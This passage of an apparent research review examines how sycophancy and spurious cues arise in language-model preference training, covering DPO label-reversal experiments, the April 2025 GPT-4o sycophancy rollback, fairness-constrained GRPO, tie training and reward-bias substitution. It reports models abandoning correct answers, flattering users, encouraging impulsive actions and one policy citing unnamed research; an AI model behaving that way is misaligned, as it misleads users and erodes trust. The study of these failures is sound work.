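|---|---|---|---|---|
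| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Adopts the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Validates the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

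Here the base models abandon correct answers most often, but the rebuttals differ from the bare objection that Yao and colleagues used. They escalate from simple disagreement to a justification and then a citation, which gives a base model that treats claims as evidence more to respond to. The models also wrote free-form answers, which another language model judged. Yao and colleagues avoided this by reading answer letters, but that method misses what a model would say in a longer reply.

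A model may also change its answer after any second message, even a neutral one. Huang and Cai (2026) subtract this effect in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on short moral accounts, such as one about putting peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", then sent either a neutral message or one that disagreed with the verdict. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the verdict changed 46% of the time after the neutral message. The raw rate of changed answers can therefore greatly overstate how much a base model yields to pressure.

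Even with this correction, most lineages yielded before post-training. In OLMo 3, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. Only 2,000 steps into the next stage, in which the developers added data containing instructions, the increase was 59 points. In the Apertus lineage, the effect stayed low until SFT. Yielding is more likely in this test than in the experiment with a bare objection because the model has to defend a verdict it didn't choose and because, with only two verdicts, rejecting one implies the other. Yao and colleagues also found that base models were less steadfast on questions with two options.

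The OLMo 3 result also makes the boundary between stages less clear, because a base model trained on instructions has already seen some of what SFT teaches. Gupta and colleagues mention a similar possibility for Qwen2.5, whose developers used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

Average rates hide a later change in which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai found that the base model predicts little about which ones a released model yields on. For Tülu 3 8B, after they accounted for the model's behaviour without pressure, predicting from its own post-DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting from a related model, trained from the same base in a different way, removed only 19%. A checkpoint from just before release should resemble the released model, so this doesn't show that preferences alone determined the pattern. But an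 auditor who tests a related model may examine the wrong questions.

### Preference pairs can create the dependence

Sycophancy rose during preference training in only four of the nine comparisons in the table above, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that this stage is not the main cause. However, three of the four increases are in OLMo 3, so a model's preference data may matter more than whether it has a preference stage.

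*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the data. The researchers asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, objected to the answers in 11 ways, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3 7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

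In nearly half of OLMo 3's DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3's SFT version on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference must come from the labels.

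Almost none of the pairs involved an objection. Only 4% of the full dataset had more than one turn, and a search of about 260,000 examples found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The model did not give in to a false claim in any of them. The likely explanation is the implicit reward that DPO learns. An answer scores high if the writer of the preferred answers would be much more likely to produce it than the writer of the rejected ones. Giving in to an objection fits that description, even though no pair contains it.

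Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Training models to imitate only the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected answers had at least as large an effect as DPO.

This also helps explain Tülu 3's results. Blank and colleagues found that its rate fell slightly after its original DPO stage, consistent with the falls that Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured for abandoned answers. The original DPO pairs came from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in those pairs with answers from the two Qwen3 models, training on the new pairs more than doubled the SFT version's rate.

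The reversed labels are the strongest evidence in these studies that preference training can cause sycophancy. They are much weaker evidence about human preferences, because the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better and nobody chose between the two. The dependence came from a difference between the models that happened to correlate with quality. To find the same mechanism in human data, researchers would need pairs of answers that people had chosen between, and would need to know which person or model wrote each answer.

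### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case from a deployed system does involve human feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

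The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked positive. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

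Shapira and colleagues consider such accounts consistent with their mechanism. They expect the most sycophancy when the people who rate the answers also wrote the prompts, as was the case here. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer, so a user's general satisfaction with a conversation doesn't cancel out.

The episode shows that an update to a widely used assistant can make it more sycophantic within days, and that ordinary measures of user approval can miss this. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and its account gives no results for a version that differed only in the feedback signal. The account also doesn't compare the model with its base model, so some of the sycophancy that the update amplified could have been there since pretraining.

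## Retraining experiments that try to remove a cue

If researchers train the same model twice, changing only how a cue appears in the training data, and the two resulting models behave differently, the data caused at least part of the behaviour. Blank and colleagues used this logic when they reversed the labels on OLMo 3's preference pairs.

In their work on factored representations, Yang and colleagues planted a phrase in the HH-RLHF dataset. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair has the phrase, it is the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of answers, whether or not people had preferred them. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2% on this test, compared with 70.6% when neither the training nor the test data contained the phrase. A model that always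 chose the answer with the phrase when only one had it, and was 70.6% accurate on the other pairs, would score about 62%. The reward model therefore seems to have relied on the phrase about as heavily as it could. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had also trained the starting model to use the phrase.

Removing a cue's effect is weaker evidence about where the effect came from, because a penalty or extra examples can suppress a habit learned from web text just as well as one learned from preferences. These experiments are more informative about whether developers can remove a model's dependence on a cue, what they need to know to do it, and what else changes when they try.

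### Matched prompts that differ in race or gender

Demir and colleagues first tested a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on the pairs of prompts they had labelled invariant. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, kept the ones whose text would be the same for either group, and scored each of these under both versions of its prompt. In this table, a positive difference means a higher score under the white or male prompt.

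| Attribute | Share scored higher under the white or male prompt | Average difference | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 69.0% | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | 73.8% | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

A bonus that every answer to a prompt receives has no effect on training, so the last two columns matter more than the average difference. Switching from the Black prompt to the white one raises the scores of answers written for the white prompt by 0.18 more than the scores of answers written for the Black prompt. For gender, the difference is 0.29. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these shifts would turn a 50% preference into 54% and 57%, respectively. The reward model slightly favours answers tailored to the race or gender in the prompt, even for requests where neither should matter.

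Some of this might happen with any edit, because an answer tends to fit the prompt it was written for. The study doesn't compare the race and gender swaps with a trivial change to the prompt, so the baseline is unknown.

The researchers then trained policies against this reward model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores, and makes the answers with positive results more likely.

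Suppose a warm answer scores 4 and a plain list scores 2 when the prompt mentions a woman, but they score 5 and 7 when it mentions a man. Normalizing within each prompt removes the extra 3 points that answers about the man receive on average, but the warm answer still gets +1 for the woman and −1 for the man. The policy learns to answer warmly when the prompt mentions a woman and with a list when it mentions a man, even though training never compares the two prompts.

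### Four ways to compare the two prompts

From the same starting model, Demir and colleagues trained one policy with ordinary GRPO and four with a modified version that connects the two prompts in a pair:

- Response matching penalises differences between the probabilities that the policy gives to each next word under the two prompts. This also penalises harmless differences, such as a changed pronoun.
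- Reward symmetrization swaps the gendered or racial words in an answer, scores the result under the other prompt, and averages the two scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5, so unequal treatment can pay off.
- Reward expectation matching penalises the squared difference between the average scores of the answers to each prompt. Scores under different prompts have no common scale, however, so the difference may come from the arbitrary bonus.
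- Transformed reward expectation matching avoids that problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt.

The penalty in the last method is

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the policy's answers to them, and τ swaps the gendered or racial words. If x is about a woman and x′ about a man, the first half asks whether answers written for the man would score as well as those written for the woman once "he" becomes "she". If the reward model adds 3 points to everything under x, both averages in the first bracket rise by 3 and their difference stays the same. Equal averages don't guarantee equal answers, though, since two quite different pieces of advice can earn the same score.

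The researchers tested the policies on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and on Difference Awareness, a multiple-choice benchmark in which groups should be treated equally on some questions but not on others. Three language models judged whether the advice, tone and assumed ability in free-form answers would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answers made unrequested comments about race or gender.

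Ordinary GRPO improved the reward on unrelated prompts, but it had the largest difference between groups on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment, and the lowest marks from the judges on all four criteria. The modified versions reached a similar reward on unrelated prompts. Transformed reward expectation matching received the highest marks. The methods only slowed the growth of the differences between groups, and none brought a policy back to the starting model's level of invariance. A stronger penalty reduced the DiscrimEval difference further but also lowered the reward and the judges' marks.

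The policy trained with response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but much worse in free text. Asked about the role of a "male change management executive", it described a general manager of organizational change. For the female version, it described an "inclusion champion" who tracks gender-specific targets. The two answers began similarly and then diverged. Reward symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of commentary on race or gender, possibly because such commentary scores well under both prompts.

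All five policies had the same starting model, reward model and prompts, so the differences between them must come from the training objective. The judges' ratings are weaker evidence. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on invariant prompts, where 1 is perfect, partly because most answers received high marks. Many of the prompts also mention the race or gender of someone other than the asker, such as a ten-year-old visiting Disneyland.

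### When the difference should matter

A policy could pass all these tests by ignoring race and gender. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second round of training that included dependent pairs, where the attribute should change the answer. They applied either reward symmetrization or transformed reward expectation matching to only the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else.

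The judges' marks for dependent pairs fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting model's under both modified versions. The modified policies also used the demographic information about as much as the ordinary one did. On gift recommendations and other requests where either tailored or equal answers are acceptable, the modified policies received higher marks whichever kind the judges were looking for.

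The benchmark results are less favourable. On multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment, ordinary GRPO and reward symmetrization gained accuracy, while transformed reward expectation matching stayed below both. The DiscrimEval difference also grew to the same size under all three methods. The researchers conclude that the model seems to learn to distinguish the two kinds of request. The free-form answers support this, but the multiple-choice results suggest that transformed reward expectation matching, which scored best on invariance, lost some sensitivity.

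### Training on ties

Tie training changes the data but not the objective. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious cue, then label one answer in each pair "preferred" at random. Suppose a model gives the answer with the cue a score advantage of 2. The training penalty is 0.13 when that answer is labelled preferred and 2.13 when the other one is, for an average of 1.13. A model that gives the cue no advantage has a penalty of 0.69 either way, so relying on the cue raises the average penalty on these pairs.

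Their theory predicts that ties shrink the cue's weight and bring the cause's weight closer to what it would be without the cue. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, the cue had a weight of 0.11 and the cause had a weight of 0.17. If 30% of the data were ties and the cue differed twice as much in them as in ordinary pairs, the cue's weight would fall to 0.04 and the cause's would rise to 0.19.

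The main test used the hotel task described earlier, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determine a hotel's true value, while spurious attributes such as lobby size correlate with it but don't determine it. The researchers made each tie from two hotels of nearly equal value, giving one the most attractive set of spurious attributes and the other the least attractive. Ties made up 30% of the training data. They also tried ties with weak contrast, in which the spurious attributes correlated with each hotel's value as usual and so hardly differed between the two hotels.

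| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With weak-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With strong-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training on strong-contrast ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% and kept accuracy on the original distribution at 92%. Weak-contrast ties produced more than half of that gain, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on separating the cue from the value. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, and making them half of the data brought it to 86.4%.

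The model probably still used the cue to some extent. If it had ignored the spurious attributes, its accuracy should have been about the same in all three tests, but it dropped by almost 10 points when the correlation disappeared. Reversing the correlation did less harm than removing it, which can happen if the model relies on the cue only weakly. A perfectly reversed cue then narrows the gap between the scores of a good hotel and a bad one without changing which scores higher, whereas random attributes can change the order of two hotels that are close in value.

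Tie training also helped in the neural-network simulation, where adding more ordinary data had made no difference. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to 70%. The benefit was small in small datasets, where sampling error caused most of the mistakes.

None of this works unless someone knows which answers are equally good. In the hotel task, the researchers could calculate which ones were. With real answers, a rater who mistakes confidence for competence might judge a confident bad answer to be as good as a hesitant good one, and random labels on such pairs would teach the model to ignore competence. Moya and colleagues found that approximate ties still work if the answers differ much more in the cue than in quality. They consider building ties systematically at scale an open problem.

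Contextual cues make ties harder to build, because both answers in a tie have the same prompt. For the medical assistant, a tie would pair a technical answer with a plain one to the same clinically worded question. A random label is right only if the asker would be equally happy with both answers, and most doctors would not be. Ties are easier to build when the cue is the date, since a short and a long answer of equal quality are still equally good in December.

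### How much developers must know about the cue

Some methods need even more information about the cue. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, target one known cue, length. They rewrite answers to be longer or shorter while keeping the meaning the same. If more than half of the rewrites reverse the reward model's preference, they attribute the original preference to length and retrain the model on length-matched pairs with the reversed label. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content. The method depends on rewrites that change nothing but length, because rewording alone could also reverse the model's preference.

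*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method from Google DeepMind and academic collaborators that needs a description of good answers but no list of cues. A language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, which makes it sensitive to that quality. To teach invariance to cues, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so they can label the pair a tie without judging whether the two are equally good.

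The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that takes both answers together, Crome raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. With a version that scores each answer separately, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.5%. In both, accuracy improved most on safety and fell slightly on ordinary chat. Crome also did better than the standard reward model and an earlier augmentation method on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and added comments, although it hadn't been trained on these edits. Every version that included ties was more robust than one trained only on the improved and degraded answers.

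These results concern cues in the answer. Attaching two answers to an unrelated question removes the original context, so this training doesn't teach the model how to treat a technical answer to a clinically worded prompt. The list of qualities can also reintroduce a cue, because a language model might reasonably include "suits a professional reader" as a quality of a good answer to a clinically worded question.

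CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues tested with the planted phrase, needs only preference pairs. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is adjusted to make that prediction fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation. A penalty also limits how much information the scoring part can hold.

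With the planted phrase, CausalRM lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy and the ordinary reward model lost 11.4. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting it, lost 4.0 points, so limiting information may account for most of the improvement.

It is less clear why the split should separate causes from cues. Training removes anything that predicts people's choices from the part that the score doesn't use. A spurious cue also predicts those choices, so training pushes it towards the scoring part along with the real causes. If a cue always accompanies a cause, no method can separate the two using preference pairs.

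| Method | What someone must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Length-matched rewrites (Kim and colleagues) | The cue, and how to change it without changing the content |
| Matched prompts (Demir and colleagues) | The cue, and for which requests it is irrelevant |
| Tie training (Moya and colleagues) | Which answers are equally good, and ideally which cue to vary |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | Which qualities make an answer good |
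| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the preference pairs |

Another source of information about what matters is the reasons that people give for their choices in words.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A reward model's accuracy on test pairs doesn't reliably predict how well a policy trained on its scores will perform. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, InfoRM was almost as accurate on new pairs as the ordinary reward model (66.1% versus 67.9%). But the policy trained on InfoRM's scores solved only 48.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained on the ordinary model's scores and 74.0% for the one trained on CausalRM's.

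Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study a related risk. When developers stop rewarding one unwanted feature, training may push the policy towards another, because such features often correlate. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer. They ran four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

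| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty had the intended effect on length and didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which means that the penalty caused them to change.

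Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by noting that phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" lengthen answers and that reward models tend to favour confident ones. A policy under pressure to be brief is therefore likely to drop such phrases. This fits the rise in stated confidence, but that rise is small, and most of the new overconfidence comes from the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out a fact before stating it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The rate at which the model gave in to users did not change significantly.

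They also re-examined a published method that fits a smooth curve relating an answer's length to its score, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

However, the correlation pools answers to many different prompts. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes several answers to one prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so only differences among those answers matter. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models now favoured shorter ones on AlpacaEval, and three of those four had a length bias larger in absolute size than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

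The method had mixed effects on the selected answers. On AlpacaEval, their quality fell below the uncorrected level for two reward models and rose above it for two others. In mathematics, one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Nothing in the audit indicated where the method would fail.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and audit data, and differ only in the policy that training starts from. Depending on the case, the correction succeeds cleanly, succeeds but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another, or just makes the answers worse. Any score calculated from the audit data is identical in all four, even if the auditor knows the true reward. To tell the cases apart, developers have to examine the answers that policies produce before and after the correction, and measure other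 unwanted features as well as the targeted one. None of the 30 published papers they surveyed reported all of this evidence. Even with all of it, developers can rule out substitution only among the features they measured.

Demir and colleagues come closer to this standard than most, since they judged the trained policies' own answers on several criteria. But they measured general quality with the same reward model they used for training, and its scores may not reflect a loss of accuracy. One of their policies told a Black user that research shows Black people who save regularly reach their goals "70% faster", without naming any research.

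For contextual cues, substitution could mean that a policy stops responding to the word "Black" and responds more strongly to a dialect or a name. The training pairs in this experiment vary only explicit words for race and gender, and the reported DiscrimEval differences also rely on explicit descriptions. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group can shift answers in different directions, so a policy that responds equally to the explicit words might still treat members of those groups unequally. Testing this would require asking the same questions with names, dialects and earlier conversations as cues, before and after retraining.

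## Tests of whether a model prefers things for people's reasons

A model can agree with people on every test item and still choose for other reasons. Suppose people always pick the technical answer for doctors and the plain one for everyone else, and in the test data the doctors all write in clinical terms and nobody else does. A model that chooses by wording alone agrees with people 100% of the time. If the wording leads to the wrong choice in one case out of twenty, agreement falls only to 95%.

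Besides testing for invariance to spurious cues, a tester has to change people's reasons and see whether the model's choices change with them. A model that ignored everything about the asker would pass a test of invariance alone.

### A two-sided test

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each test item has a health question, a line about the asker's background and two fixed answers, one technical and one plain. The model picks the answer that suits the asker better. People have said that they prefer technical answers for askers with medical training, so training is the stated reason and clinical wording is the cue. The tester then does four things:

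1. Write 200 pairs that change only the cue. The question goes from everyday to clinical wording, while the background line and both answers stay the same.
2. Write 200 pairs that change only the stated reason. The background line goes from "I have no medical training" to "I'm a kidney specialist", and the question keeps its wording.
3. Measure baseline sensitivity. Run unchanged prompts again to see how often the choice changes by chance, then paraphrase 200 items without changing the style or the background.
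4. Show all the pairs to people and ask them to make the same choices.

The table gives the number of pairs, out of 200, in which the preferred answer changed. Rerunning an unchanged prompt changes the preferred answer in 6 of 200 pairs for models A to D.

| | Paraphrase only | Cue changed | Stated reason changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 14 | 150 |
| Model A | 16 | 18 | 144 |
| Model B | 16 | 110 | 22 |
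| Model C | 16 | 104 | 140 |
| Model D | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Model E | 70 | 76 | 82 |

Model A responds much as people do. With 200 pairs in each set, the margin of error on the difference between 18 and 16 changes is about 5 or 6 percentage points, so the model could still depend slightly on wording. Model B uses the wording instead of the background, but it would score well on ordinary data where the two nearly always match. Model C uses both, so its developers need to reduce its use of the wording without changing its use of the background. Model D passes the invariance test because its choices don't depend on the asker at all. Model E changes its choice so often under any edit that neither of its other results stands out.

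The counts need two further checks. The first is whether the changes mostly go in one direction. If 98 of model C's 104 changes under clinical wording go towards the technical answer, the model has learned to link clinical wording with technical answers. The second is whether the model and people change their choices on the same pairs. Model A's 144 changes and people's 150 would overlap on about 108 pairs even if they were unrelated, so a real match needs an overlap much closer to 144.

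The people's row can also show that the tester was wrong about people's reasons. If people changed their choices in 100 of the cue pairs, wording would be one of their reasons, or they would be using it to judge how much the asker really knows. If they changed only 15 choices when the background changed, medical training would not be their reason, even if they had said it was.

The people's row in the medical example has its own weakness, because a tester can show a doctor the same question in two styles but can't take away her training. The reason pairs therefore measure which answer people think would suit the described asker, and those people could be wrong about what laypeople want. A model may also respond to the phrase "kidney specialist" but miss other signs of the same training, so the prompts should indicate the asker's background in several ways. The test covers only the cues and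 reasons that someone thought to vary. Demir and colleagues drew the same distinction with their invariant and dependent prompts, but they decided for themselves what was relevant.

### Can people say why they chose?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that asking people for their reasons, though the easiest way to find them, often gives wrong answers. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

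People also named influences that had no effect. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. Such explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A rater who favours whichever answer comes second is unlikely to give its position as a reason, and raters are also unlikely to report many of the other cues in preference data.

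The two psychologists discuss the limits of this evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have known that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking foolish. The studies also don't rule out that people could sometimes report their reasons accurately, for instance if they paid close attention while choosing.

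In a later experiment, individual people explained choices they hadn't made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by the most generous count. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

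In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with preference labelling. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, and on four trials each, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They reported 9% of the swaps. One participant picked an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

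The swap casts doubt on rationales that people write after choosing, since these may describe whatever is on the screen. It doesn't make the original label wrong, because it came after the choice. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and a labelling system that kept both in view would probably get more reliable reasons.

### The replies

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some form of awareness, and some people who raised no objection wrote reasons that fitted their original choice.

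Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) give a broader reply in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported ones for each person. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Excluding participants who had used only one attribute lowered the averages slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

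Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together. Only 40% of these participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts. That assumption may be why the earlier studies found less self-knowledge. People also reported their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. They were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used.

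These results are compatible with those of the stocking experiment. The nine attributes of the homes were on the screen and were sensible things to care about, and Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports under those conditions. None of the attributes was an irrelevant cue such as position. Raters can therefore probably say how much they value accuracy against brevity, but their failure to mention a cue is poor evidence that it had no effect.

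A person's reason can mean three different things, and each needs a different measurement. For example, a rater might pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers and write that it was more accurate.

| Kind of reason | In this example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The reason the person states | Accuracy | Ask for a rationale |
| The feature that moved the choice | Confidence | Change one feature at a time and repeat the choice |
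| The reason the person would endorse on reflection | Probably accuracy | Show the person the effect of confidence and ask whether it should count |

Ordinary preference training fits raters' choices, so it targets whatever feature influenced those choices. If a response's confidence influenced them, confidence is not a spurious feature under the causal definition. Most developers would presumably prefer the model to learn the reasons that raters endorse. The people's row in the two-sided test measures only what influences choices, so a tester who wants to measure endorsed reasons has to add a second interview.

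### Recovering reasons from the choices

Most preference datasets contain no rationales, so some researchers try to work out the reasons from the choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps:

1. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences, with about four active in each pair.
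2. Have a language model describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and drop the descriptions that don't match the feature's behaviour on new pairs.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. A few readable features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so these figures apply to matters of taste and judgement.

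Some annotators in the Community dataset explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the active features. The rate was 33.3% for four random inactive features, so much of the agreement would occur by chance. A match also shows only that a stated reason resembles a feature correlated with choices, and neither is necessarily why the person chose as they did.

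In that dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. About 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. The annotators probably objected to the irrelevance. A reward model that learned "sustainability is bad" would fit the data but mark down good answers to questions about the environment.

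The method can also guide changes to the data. Users of Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%. The original labels had therefore taught the model to favour unsafe answers, whatever the users' motives were.

This approach mostly can't detect contextual cues, because its features describe differences between answers. Adding the prompt to the embeddings didn't improve prediction.

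*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for deriving written principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers give a language model the pairs, marked with the choices, and ask it for rules that would explain those choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar rules and keeps those that best predict the choices. A language model then picks an answer from each new pair using only this short list, which the researchers call a constitution.

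On human judgements from AlpacaEval, a model given the principles agreed with people about as often as the same model without them. Its default preferences were already close to theirs, so the agreement can't be credited to the principles. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels and extracted new principles from 65 of the reversed pairs. On 65 other pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with the new principles and 27% without them, so the principles clearly carried information about the choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the result also depends on the model that uses them.

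Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using six language models and three datasets. A language model that read the principles and both answers predicted 64.5% of held-out choices, while a majority vote across the principles predicted 60.7%. The two methods used the same principles but picked the same answer only 73.4% of the time. A list such as "prefer accurate answers" and "prefer brief answers" has no rule for cases where the more accurate answer is longer, so the judging model resolves the conflict using its own preferences.

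Individual principles were also ambiguous. When two different models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured roughly 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of one model. The researchers then discarded weak principles and rewrote doubtful ones using examples where those principles had failed. This brought the two procedures to 65.5% and 64.6% accuracy and raised their agreement to 78.4%.

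Very different lists of features or principles can predict people's choices equally well, so accurate prediction doesn't identify a unique set of reasons. Held-out pairs contain the same correlations as the training pairs, so a principle based on a correlate of people's choices can predict them as well as one based on a cause. To test whether a recovered feature or principle is a cause, a tester could edit answers to change only that feature and ask people to choose again.

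### Training a reward model on stated reasons

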